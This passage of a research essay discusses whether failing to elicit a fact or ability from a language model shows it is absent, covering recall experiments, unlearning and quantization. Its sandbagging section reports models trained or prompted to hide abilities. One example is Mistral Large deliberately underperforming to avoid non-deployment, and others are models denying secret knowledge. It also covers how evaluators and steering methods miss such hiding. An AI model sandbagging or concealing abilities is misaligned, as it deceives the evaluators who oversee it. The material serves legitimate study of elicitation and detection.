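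They trained a small model of the GPT-2 type on these biographies until it could reproduce them almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and asked it the same kinds of questions about the other half. The model had seen those people's biographies but no questions about them. The results depended on how the biographies had presented the facts:

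| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, in the same fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, shuffled into five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

The 9.7% is an average over the six details. The model got the date of birth right for about a third of the people and the other details for about 5%. The date of birth always came straight after the name.

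That exception suggests what went wrong, and Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to confirm it. They fed biographies to the trained models and tried to read each detail from the internal states before the text reached it. In the model trained on single biographies, probes for the employer were only about 2% accurate from just after the name until just before the text stated the employer, when accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had learned to produce the right employer from a name, date, city, university and subject together. A question supplies only the name, so it lacks most of what the model uses to find the answer.

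When the details came in many orders, the name was the only thing that always came before the employer. The model then learned to connect every detail with the name, and a probe could read all six details almost perfectly before the text had stated any of them.

These results weaken the converse argument, because fine-tuning is one of the most powerful elicitation methods. It failed to bring out facts that were certainly in the weights, even in a model with 682 million parameters trained for 1,350 passes over the biographies. Prompting with the opening of the biography, which is about the weakest kind of prompt, brought out the same facts almost every time. A method that is stronger in general can therefore be much less likely to detect a particular fact.

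This problem is probably milder in commercial models than in the model that scored 9.7%. Their training data describes well-known people in many different ways, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that including varied biographies of some people also improved answers about people who had only one. Mixing questions about half of the people into the original training helped in a similar way, raising accuracy on the other half to 86.6% even when each person had only one biography. Facts that appear in only one document, in one wording, are the most likely to be stored in a form that questions can't bring out.

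### Facts that later training displaces

Varied examples also affect whether a model can still use a fact after it has learned others. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Alibaba's Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They taught each fact either by repeating one statement in two formats or by giving 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences.

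Right after training on a fact, the models trained by repetition could often state it but not use it. For example, when asked whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen, a model might reply only that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C. Counting such replies as correct raised these models' scores by 26 to 28 percentage points, compared with 3 or 4 points for the models trained on varied examples. After training on all twenty facts, the models trained by repetition correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts, while those trained on varied examples correctly answered 46%.

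O'Neill and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on a fact depended almost entirely on how they taught it later facts, rather than on how they had taught the original one. They taught the model one fact, either through repeated statements or through varied examples, and then taught it ten more by either method. Accuracy on the original fact fell to 8% or 9% when the ten came as repeated statements, but stayed between 44% and 48% when they came as varied examples.

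O'Neill and colleagues then tested whether the forgotten facts were gone from the weights. In 54 cases where a model trained by repetition failed every question about a fact, they measured the probability the model still assigned to a plain statement of that fact. Teaching had raised the logarithm of this probability, and a median of 69% of the rise remained. For instance, if teaching had made a statement a million times more probable, it would still be about 14,000 times more probable than before teaching. About 69% of the wrong answers contained material from a later fact, so the questions seem to have brought out the wrong memory.

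This is decent evidence that something about the facts survived, but it doesn't show that anyone could recover them, and O'Neill and colleagues say they did not demonstrate recovery. The evidence also rests on one statement per fact. Training on a series of odd claims might make a model assign higher probability to odd claims in general, which one could check by measuring the probability of similar claims it had never learned. Even with varied examples, the training also lowered the average score on a small set of unrelated tasks from 81% to 62%, so part of the failure may have had nothing to do with recall.

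### The reversal curse

A model sometimes fails to recall a fact because of which part of the fact the question starts from. For example, a model may correctly name the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester, when asked where the band Oasis played their first gig, but fail to name Oasis when asked which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk. Berglund and colleagues called this the reversal curse. A model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B.

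The biography experiments suggest that a model can fail to recall a fact because of the order in which its training text presented it. A sentence that begins with Oasis and ends with the Boardwalk trains a model to recall the club when given the band, but does little to train the reverse. An evaluator who asked only which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk might wrongly conclude that the model had never learned where Oasis first played.

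People disagree about whether such a model lacks the link from the club to the band or has it and can't use it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, favour the second view. They asked 13 models questions in both directions, with and without a choice of four answers. Nearly all the models did worse on reversed questions without the choices, but with them the reversed questions were no harder, and for nine models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have the link in both directions, since they recognise the right answer when it is among the choices.

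That inference seems doubtful, because a list of answers lets a model use the association in the direction it learned. When "Oasis" is among the options, the model can retrieve the Boardwalk from the band's name and match it to the club in the question, without a link from the club to the band. Under either interpretation, the weights store the fact that connects the two, but the open question failed to bring it out.

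### How often frontier models fail to recall what they store

The multiple-choice comparison comes from a larger benchmark, WikiProfile, which Calderon and colleagues built to find out whether a model that gets a fact wrong never stored it or just can't recall it. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the Scottish band Love and Money.

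Two of the questions test whether a model has encoded the fact, meaning that it can reproduce it in the original context. In one, the model has to continue the Wikipedia text from just before the answer, in this case after "along with bassist". A chat model might continue sensibly without giving the name, so the other ends the passage with a question asking for it. Four more questions test knowledge without the passage. Two ask who the bassist was, in different words, and two ask which band Paterson helped to form. The last four are multiple-choice versions of these.

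Each model answered every question eight times, and another language model marked the answers. A model passed a question if it gave more clearly right answers than clearly wrong ones. Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as encoded if the model passed at least one of the two questions with the passage, and as known if it passed all four without it. They asked all but the encoding questions both with and without "thinking", in which the model writes out reasoning before it answers.

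The table shows the percentage of facts in each group for five of the 13 models. (A few facts that a model got right only by thinking, without having encoded them, make up the rest.)

| Model | Not encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
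| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, two of the leading models at the time, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them.

Failure to recall a fact is therefore stronger evidence that the fact is not stored in some models than in others. When Gemini 3 Pro failed on a fact even with thinking, the fact was still encoded 87% of the time, so concluding that it was not stored would usually have been wrong. For Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, that conclusion would have been right 87% of the time.

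Failures also depended on how well known a fact was. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled about 85% from the popular pages and 63% from the obscure ones. A failure to answer is therefore the weakest evidence that a model lacks a fact when the fact is obscure, which is also when an evaluator is most likely to suspect that the model lacks it. Rewording a question made no significant difference.

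Part of the gap between encoding and knowledge comes from the definitions, since a model needs to pass only one question to have encoded a fact but four to know it. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing any question, with or without the passage, and each result was independent. It would seem to have encoded 99% of the facts but to know only 66%. Real results for the same fact are surely not independent, so the true effect must be smaller. A fairer comparison uses only the direct questions. GPT-5 passed both of them for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, but it could reproduce the rest, about one in six, only in context.

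### What thinking recovers

In models trained to reason before they answer, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. It helped most where direct recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it added about 20 percentage points on obscure facts and 11 on popular ones. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones.

This is surprising, because none of the questions needs several steps of reasoning. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking might produce more varied answers, so that one of the eight is right by luck. Thinking might also let the model infer the answer, for example by reasoning that Oasis came from Manchester and that new bands there often played at the Boardwalk. Or it might help the model find the stored fact, as people sometimes remember a name by recalling other things about the person.

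For the models trained to reason, more varied answers can't be the main reason thinking helped, because it made their correct answers more consistent. Gemma 3 reasoned only because the prompt told it to, and thinking made its correct answers less consistent, so luck may explain much of its gain. It is harder to rule out that the models inferred answers instead of recalling them. Thinking recovered at most about 20% of the facts that a model had not encoded, which suggests that it mostly works on stored facts. But as Calderon and colleagues acknowledge, a model that hasn't encoded a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it. Their preference for recall as the explanation seems reasonable for facts like a bassist's name, which would be hard to deduce.

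### Could the source passage give the answer away?

All the WikiProfile results depend on the passage helping a model recall facts it already stores. If the passage instead let the model guess the answer, some facts classed as encoded would never have been in the weights, and the apparent failures to recall them would be missing knowledge. The passages are usually around 100 words long, so they could make guessing a good deal easier.

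Calderon and colleagues had a language model pick out answers that a reader couldn't guess from the preceding text, and only about 36% of the candidates survived a further check. They turned thinking off for the encoding questions to leave less room for inference. They also tried a much stricter standard that required a model to be right virtually every time, and the leading models still met it for nearly all the facts. That makes lucky guesses unlikely, though a model that could confidently infer the answer would also meet the standard.

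Gemma 3 1B completed only 14% of the facts from the same passages, so understanding English isn't enough to infer most of the answers from the text. But a larger model is also better at guessing, and we can't tell how much better from a small model's result.

Tulving and Pearlstone could check for guessing more directly, because they knew how often people who had never heard the lists would come up with the right words. An equivalent test here would give the models passages about events after their training, with the same kinds of answers removed. WikiProfile relies on the choice of facts instead, so the rate of successful guessing is unknown.

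We can at least work out how high it would have to be. If a model has stored a share $e$ of the facts and can guess a share $g$ of the others from the passage, then the share it appears to have encoded is

$$e + (1 - e)\,g$$

For GPT-5 this share was 95.3%. If it could guess half of the facts it hadn't stored, it would actually have stored about 91%, and about 29% of all the facts would still be stored but not directly recalled. To explain the whole gap, GPT-5 would have to guess about 88% of the facts it hadn't stored, and guess each one correctly in more than half of repeated attempts. It is hard to believe that it could guess this well when the missing word is, for example, the name of a bassist in a 1980s Scottish band.

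## Abilities hidden on purpose

Usually nobody knows for certain what a model stores, so nobody can tell how often a failed test has missed an ability the model has. Airports can't count the knives that screeners miss either, so they test screeners by planting knives in some bags. Similarly, researchers train a language model to hide an ability it has, then check which elicitation methods bring the ability back. Every failure is then a known miss, and the share of successes estimates a method's detection rate. The second premise of the converse argument depends on that rate.

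Most of this research is about sandbagging, or performing below one's ability in an evaluation. A developer might train a model to sandbag, or a model might do so because of a goal it picked up in training. Either way, the evaluator sees a low score and may wrongly conclude that the model can't do the task.

Researchers often report how much of the hidden performance a method brings back:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{score after elicitation} - \text{score while hidden}}{\text{full score} - \text{score while hidden}}$$

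If a model scores 20% while hiding an ability, 80% at its best and 65% after elicitation, the recovery is 75%, because elicitation regained 45 of the 60 hidden percentage points. This figure describes a single model, and estimating a detection rate requires many models.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, fine-tuned models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. For example, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote good programs with the password and programs like those of Pythia-1B without it. The password contains no information about programming, so the good programs show that the ability was still in the weights.

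They count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the ability itself. Telling a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not. This definition builds in premise 3 of the forward argument.

Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to restore the abilities by fine-tuning, without using the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programs and worked maths problems, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, required a few hundred demonstrations. The researchers suggest this is because a one-letter answer carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise.

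Demonstrations of one hidden ability usually unlocked others too. This worked between programming and maths. It often worked even when each subject had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with. Demonstrations from a subject that had never been locked were much less effective.

Fine-tuning failed or fell short in several cases:

- When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often far worse than with the password, no matter how many demonstrations they saw.
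- On a task that involved explaining mistakes in programs, good reference answers never brought back full performance. Answers from the strong model that the locked one had learned to imitate when given the password came very close to doing so.
- With no demonstrations, only right-or-wrong marks, reinforcement learning recovered most of the programming ability but did worse on maths. The locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which is so bad at maths that there were few correct solutions to reinforce.

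The first of these matters for real evaluations. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, so a low score was weaker evidence than it seemed that Claude 3 lacked those abilities. The problem would be worse for a model whose hidden abilities exceed those of any available demonstrator, human or machine.

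### Restored or retaught?

Although fine-tuning changes the weights, it probably restored these models' abilities rather than teaching them again, because it used so little data. One program can't teach a model to program. An answer to a four-option question carries at most 2 bits, so 300 answers carry at most 600 bits, or 75 bytes, far too little to hold the knowledge that MMLU tests. Training on one subject also brought back abilities in others, which is good evidence of restoration, since solutions to maths problems don't teach programming.

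The weak model offers a rough control. Before using Pythia-1B as the model to imitate, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned it on the strong model's answers to about 380 programming problems, a tenth of the total, and it stayed weak. Pythia-1B is much smaller than the locked model, so it may learn less from each example, but it was trained on hundreds of demonstrations, far more than the one given to the locked model.

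Someone without the password can't check a result this way. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested what investigators could work out without it. At AISI, one team prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 70B, two of which hid abilities, and a second team had to find out which ones. Using transcripts, prompts and probes, the second team classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one of the two that hid abilities and wrongly flagged the other three. When allowed to train the models, it classified two correctly.

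Training on one correct demonstration of the evaluation task restored full performance in both sandbagging models. But it sometimes raised the scores of the harmless models too, so a higher score didn't show that anyone had hidden an ability. The harmless models may have been underperforming for ordinary reasons, such as answering in an awkward format, or they may have learned something from the demonstration. Anyone accusing a developer of hiding an ability would have to rule out both explanations.

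Like Greenblatt and colleagues, Taylor and colleagues found that training on tasks where the models weren't hiding anything didn't help. An evaluator therefore has to demonstrate something close to the hidden ability, which requires guessing what it is.

### Steering and a second way of hiding

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering as ways to elicit hidden abilities. Steering changes a model's internal states while it runs, as Dingeto did with the direction for right answers. Some of the models had only an ordinary password lock. For the others, the researchers added circuit-breaking, which trains a model's internal states as well as its answers to differ when the password is absent.

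On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out both kinds of hidden ability, but steering failed. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning brought out abilities hidden by circuit-breaking. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning whenever evaluators can use it, and report that combining methods seems to help.

The failure of steering turned out to depend on how one steers. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, replaced the usual approach, which adds a fixed push in some direction, with one that sets the position along that direction to a chosen value. It works like this:

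1. Record the internal states of the locked model with and without the password. The difference between the two averages gives a direction $v$, scaled to length 1.
2. Measure how far along $v$ the unlocked states lie on average. Call this $t$.
3. While the model answers new questions without the password, replace each internal state $h$ at a few chosen layers with

$$h - (h \cdot v)\,v + t\,v$$

The middle term removes the state's own position along $v$, and the last term puts it where the unlocked states are.

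In one small Qwen model, the locked states lay at −28 and the unlocked ones at +68. Accuracy stayed low until the position had moved about 61% of the way from locked to unlocked, to roughly +31, and then rose steeply. Setting the position to zero, a common form of steering, moves it only 29% of the way and recovered about a third of the hidden performance. Moving it to +68 recovered 98%. So steering in exactly the right direction will still look like a failure if it stops short of the threshold.

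Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this method recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance on a school science test, while fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. Random directions recovered almost nothing. The edit was the same for every question, so it can't have contained the answers, and they must have come from the weights.

The 94% to 101% figure is too high as a detection rate, though, because the method needs examples of the model behaving honestly, and Le and colleagues used the password to get them. Two to five pairs of examples were enough, but an evaluator who has the password doesn't need to elicit anything. When Le and colleagues estimated the direction without the password and moved from the science test to a test of dangerous knowledge, recovery fell to about 28%.

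The locks were also unusually easy to notice. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 98 points lower without the password, so the locked model got at least 98% of the questions wrong. Random guessing among four options would get about 75% wrong. To do that much worse than chance, a model has to recognise the right answers and avoid them, so an evaluator who looked at the scores carefully would not have concluded that this model lacked the knowledge. When a model imitates a weaker one instead, its failures look ordinary.

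### Detection depends on how the content was hidden

The direction that Le and colleagues found hardly depended on the subject of the hidden answers, since a direction taken from school science questions also unlocked answers about biological weapons. But it did depend on how the model came to hide them. A direction taken from a model prompted to answer wrongly recovered about 0% in a model locked by fine-tuning, even though the underlying model and the questions were the same.

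The method failed completely against circuit-breaking. On their own circuit-broken versions of a small Qwen model, recovery was −11%, compared with 99% for the same edit on the ordinary lock. Fine-tuning and the other methods they tried recovered 19% at most. With the password, the models still scored within four points of the original. Someone without the password who saw all of these methods fail would have been wrong to conclude that the ability was gone.

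The measured recovery also depends on how answers are scored. Le and colleagues tested the new steering method on a circuit-broken model released by Hofstätter and colleagues. The method seemed to recover 89% when they looked only at which answer letter the model ranked highest. When they let the model write freely, much of its text was incoherent, and recovery with coherent text was 35%.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, using four Mistral models from Hofstätter and colleagues. Each kind of hiding had a base model and one also trained to follow instructions ("instruct"). The table shows percentage accuracy; guessing would score about 25%.

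| Method | Password lock, base | Password lock, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Random noise added to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning a small adapter | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
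| Training adjustments to selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

The last row shows their own method, which they built without using the password. It looks for attention heads (parts of the attention layers) whose activity becomes less coordinated with that of related heads when the model underperforms, and trains small corrections to those heads only.

No method came first on all four models. The two prompting methods were about equally good on the password-locked models, but on the circuit-broken base model one got the best score of all and the other did little better than guessing. On the circuit-broken instruct model, both scored close to 25%, so an evaluator who relied on prompting would have had no reason to suspect a hidden ability.

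The fine-tuning rows are surprising because fine-tuning did badly on password locks, where Le and colleagues and Greenblatt and colleagues found that it worked well, and did better on circuit-breaking, which is supposedly harder. The choice of demonstrations may be the reason. Niyigaba and colleagues used only four in their main experiments, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. The four came from MMLU, but Le and colleagues describe the password-locked Mistral models as hiding answers to a test of dangerous knowledge. Fine-tuning covers too many different setups to have a single detection rate, and results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points for full fine-tuning on the first model.

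Noise has also given conflicting results. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added random numbers to models' weights, reasoning that this would often damage the hiding before the ability. The best noisy versions of two password-locked models scored about three and five times as high as the same models without noise. When the prompt included the password, noise brought almost no improvement, as expected if nothing was hidden. Yet Le and colleagues recovered at most 3% with noise on their eleven models.

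Part of the conflict comes from what the studies measured. Tice and colleagues reported the best of about 500 noisy versions, and when the starting score is tiny, a model can improve fivefold, from 4% to 20%, and still do badly. Such an improvement can be enough to raise suspicion that the model is hiding abilities, which was their main aim, without showing how capable it is.

### The secret word that came out in translation

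Whether a hidden fact can be elicited depends on the method, as it does with hidden abilities. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use certain knowledge while denying that they had it. One model gave hints about a secret word but never said the word. Another gave advice suited to a user of a particular gender but claimed not to know the user's gender. A third followed coded instructions in the prompt without revealing what they meant. A smaller language model then tried to guess each secret from the output of an elicitation method.

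The most effective method was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let the model continue. It revealed the secret more than 90% of the time for the gender and the coded instructions, but nearly always failed for the secret word. In preliminary tests, the researchers tried ten openings, and all had a success rate of 0% without added noise.

They then looked more closely at a model whose word was "gold". When they started the reply for it, the model rarely refused to continue, but it usually named a wrong word, such as "secret". When they only asked for the word in another language, it still refused. When they did both, it often gave the correct word in translation.

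Cywiński and colleagues suggest that training had suppressed the English token "gold" without suppressing the concept or the words for it in other languages. The training examples for this task contained hints about the word but never the word itself, so the model must have inferred it from what the hints had in common. An evaluator who tested only in English would have had good reason to think the model had no secret word, especially since it named the wrong word.

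Even the successes depended on the exact wording of the opening. For the model that knew the user's gender, ten openings with nearly the same meaning had success rates between 45% and 88%, where guessing would get 50%. The researchers chose the opening that most often revealed the secret they had planted. A real investigator who doesn't know the secret can't choose this way, so the 90% figure is probably higher than they would get in practice.

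A detection rate measured on planted cases applies only to the ways of hiding used in those cases, and testing more cases won't produce one rate that covers every way. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can find some kinds of planted behaviour in some classifiers, even with full access to the weights.

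### Do planted cases resemble natural ones?

Planted abilities may be easier to recover than naturally hidden ones. Greenblatt and colleagues note that a password lock may be a simple rule, whereas a natural failure could depend on the context in complicated ways. They had also trained their models to be especially good at the hidden tasks, which may have made those abilities easier to recover. To check whether the lock was easy to remove because it had been added later, they trained very small models with the lock from the start. Unlocking these took two to four times as much data, which was still a small amount.

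Taylor and colleagues likewise warn that models that sandbag because of their own goals may resist training better than password-locked ones. But they also say natural cases could be easier in one way, because a model that decides to sandbag may write out its plan while reasoning, and a model trained directly to underperform has no such plan.

Some experiments come closer to natural sandbagging. Tice and colleagues put Mistral Large in a simulated workplace where it found a note saying that the developer would not deploy it if it did too well at maths. Nobody told it to underperform, but it solved only about 67% of 30 school maths problems and mentioned the threshold in its reasoning. Two versions of the model with added noise solved all 30. The evidence is limited because the researchers wrote the note themselves and used only 30 problems.

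Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation, with no password involved. Their steering method recovered 95% to 101% of the hidden performance on single-letter answers. On longer answers, it failed for three of the four models, although their text remained as fluent as before. The result for longer answers is probably more relevant, since most dangerous tasks require them.

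*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) proposes a more natural test, using Chinese models that censor certain subjects. Nobody planted the models' knowledge of these subjects for an experiment, and a tester can check the answers against other sources. But nobody can be sure which facts a given model learned, so failing to elicit a fact doesn't necessarily mean the method missed something the model knows.

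The invented biographies from Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the most important difference may be whether a model can already use what it stores. Nobody had tried to hide those facts, yet fine-tuning mostly failed to bring them out when each person had only one biography, because the models had never been able to answer questions about them. A password-locked model already does the task when it gets the password, and one demonstration was often enough to make it do the task without the password. We can therefore probably learn little from detection rates on locked models about content like the single-biography facts.

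## Testing whether unlearning removed the content

Developers use unlearning to try to remove personal data that people have asked them to delete, copyrighted text and dangerous knowledge from a model. Researchers then need to find out whether the content is still in the weights, whereas they know an ability is still there when they have hidden it on purpose.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

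Exact unlearning produces a model that nobody can tell apart from one retrained from scratch without the data, even by examining the weights. Two training runs on the same data give different weights, so the comparison is between the models that each procedure tends to produce. Approximate unlearning only requires the model's outputs to be similar to those of the retrained model. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, explain that exact unlearning is impractical for large language models, so developers approximate it, usually by fine-tuning.

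Even exact unlearning doesn't guarantee that the content is gone, because the model may also have learned it from near-duplicates that stayed in the data, as in Liu and colleagues' retraining experiment.

Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, divide unlearning methods into those meant to remove content from the model and those meant only to suppress it, so that the model behaves as if the content were gone. Suppression may be enough to stop a chatbot from giving ordinary users dangerous instructions, but a deletion request under privacy law may call for removal. Ren and colleagues conclude that many methods meant to remove content probably only suppress it.

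### Why failing to answer doesn't show removal

Gradient ascent, the best-known method meant for removal, adjusts the weights to make a text less probable, whereas ordinary training makes it more probable. This pushes the model to make errors when the content comes up, but it does not necessarily undo the training, because the model can produce those errors by recognising the content and then answering badly.

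Ren and colleagues describe some evidence that this is what happens. After a model was trained to unlearn some of the invented authors in TOFU, its internal states for questions about them moved far from its states for questions about authors it had never seen. If the model had forgotten the first group, its states for the two groups should have been similar. Placing a question about supposedly forgotten content next to an ordinary question also made unlearned models fail the ordinary one.

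Lee and colleagues showed more directly that outputs can't show whether unlearning removed the content. They trained a model of 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a control model of the same design on only the English. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its output probabilities on both languages were almost identical to the control's, which is a nearly perfect result by the standard of approximate unlearning. Yet when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster.

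They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to match the control's outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the control did. The three models therefore had nearly the same outputs but differed in how much Korean their weights still held, and comparing those outputs alone could not have revealed the difference.

### Rephrased questions and rounded weights

The mildest test is to ask the question differently. Ren and colleagues report that a model unlearned by gradient ascent could fail a TOFU question but answer correctly when given only part of it. In another study they cite, automatically searching for text to add to the prompt recovered 54% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. A correct answer to a partial question is better evidence of retention, because optimised text can itself supply information. Soft tokens can supply far more, which makes them useless for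 testing retention.

Some newer methods do well on such tests. For example, *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) reports that its method held up against translated questions and lost little effectiveness under jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions. But there are many more ways to ask a question than a test can cover, so success on a few is weak evidence that a method will hold up against the rest.

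A stranger test is to round the weights. Developers often store each weight with fewer bits so that a model runs on cheaper hardware, which is called quantization. With $N$ bits, a common rule rounds every weight in a group to the nearest multiple of

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{largest absolute weight in the group}}{2^{N-1}}$$

If the largest weight is 0.08 and $N$ is 4, the step is 0.01. Suppose unlearning moved a weight from 0.0337 to 0.0342. Both values round to 0.03, so rounding erases the change. With 8 bits the steps are 16 times finer, and the two values round to different numbers.

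Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that rounding a model's weights can restore much of the knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove. Unlearning methods that also try to protect a model's general usefulness left an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge, but this rose to 83% after the weights were rounded to 4 bits. With one method applied to the Harry Potter novels, the figure rose from 13% to about 89%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how little these methods change the weights, since bigger changes would damage the model.

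Recovery by simple rounding is unusually clean evidence for the forward argument because the rounded weights are calculated from the unlearned weights alone, with no prompt or training example that could supply the content. Any information in the rounded weights must already have been in the unlearned weights.

A lack of recovery after quantization is much weaker evidence about what the network stores than recovery is. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) allowed some recovery on news articles, where a score for remembered knowledge rose from about 19 to 29, but none on books. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) describes a method that makes the forgetting insensitive to small changes in the weights, so a fact that was only suppressed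 would also stay hidden after rounding.

### Fine-tuning on related text

Fine-tuning is a stronger test, but here again the procedure itself may supply the content. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tried to avoid this by using text that didn't contain the answers. They made a model unlearn material about biological and computer attacks, then fine-tuned it on general paragraphs based on public articles, such as introductions to influenza. Another language model scored its answers to 70 questions on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent and 6.2 after the fine-tuning, close to the level before unlearning.

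In one experiment, researchers made a model unlearn a passage from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, then fine-tuned it on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione, with none of the book's text. The model could then reproduce parts of the passage word for word. Facts about the characters can't supply an author's exact sentences, so this is strong evidence that those sentences were still stored in the weights after unlearning.

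The influenza result is a little weaker. Hu and colleagues made sure the paragraphs contained no direct answers, but general biology may help a model work out an answer or write something a judge finds convincing. The result also depends on the measure. For RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles the model's internal states when the content comes up, fine-tuning brought back multiple-choice answers but not sentence completions.

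A small experiment with names suggests when such fine-tuning works. Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of names that included the pair "Anthony Mark", then made it unlearn them until it never produced the pair. They then fine-tuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony" and never included "Mark". The model eventually produced the pair again in every test when it had appeared seven times in each original list, in 23% of tests when it had appeared three times, and in none when it had appeared once. A failure to recover content is therefore weaker evidence of removal when the content was only weakly linked to the fine-tuning text.

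The relevance of the training text also mattered. Training on lists of women's names brought back the pair "Anthony Mark" 20% of the time, and training on gibberish did so 9% of the time. Gibberish can't teach a model that "Mark" follows "Anthony", so even this small effect suggests that the model had retained the pair.

### Training on some facts and testing others

Hu and colleagues also unlearned Harry Potter text from a model, then fine-tuned it on excerpts from that text, leaving out every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger". When the unlearning had been light, the model produced her name in more than 70% of tests. But the characters in a novel are connected, so the excerpts may have helped the model guess.

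Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to block that reply. They begin with a strict definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and let $U(\theta)$ be the weights after unlearning. The fact is gone if

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. In other words, the weights would be no different, apart from chance, if the organisation had been founded in the other year. This is the dependence sense of "stored". Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it as follows:

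1. Collect facts that the model knows and that nobody could guess from one another.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Split them at random into a training group and a held-out group.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on the training group.
5. Test it on the held-out group.

A tester can fine-tune the model on some of the unlearned facts and then ask about the rest. Suppose a model has learned the birth years of 785 invented people, each year chosen at random, and a developer then unlearns them all. The tester fine-tunes the model on 628 of the birth years, including Aidan Li's (1965), and asks about the other 157 in multiple-choice questions with four options each. Learning Li's birth year doesn't help the model guess Alla Nelles's, so if it no longer stores hers, it has a 25% chance of answering correctly. Guessing on all 157 questions would give about 39 right answers and almost never more than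 55.

If the model gets 110 right, it must have kept many of the birthdays. Assuming that it knows a share $s$ and guesses the others,

$$s + \frac{1-s}{4} = \frac{110}{157}, \qquad s \approx 0.60$$

The training can't have taught it those years. It must have undone something more general, such as a learned tendency to get birthdays wrong.

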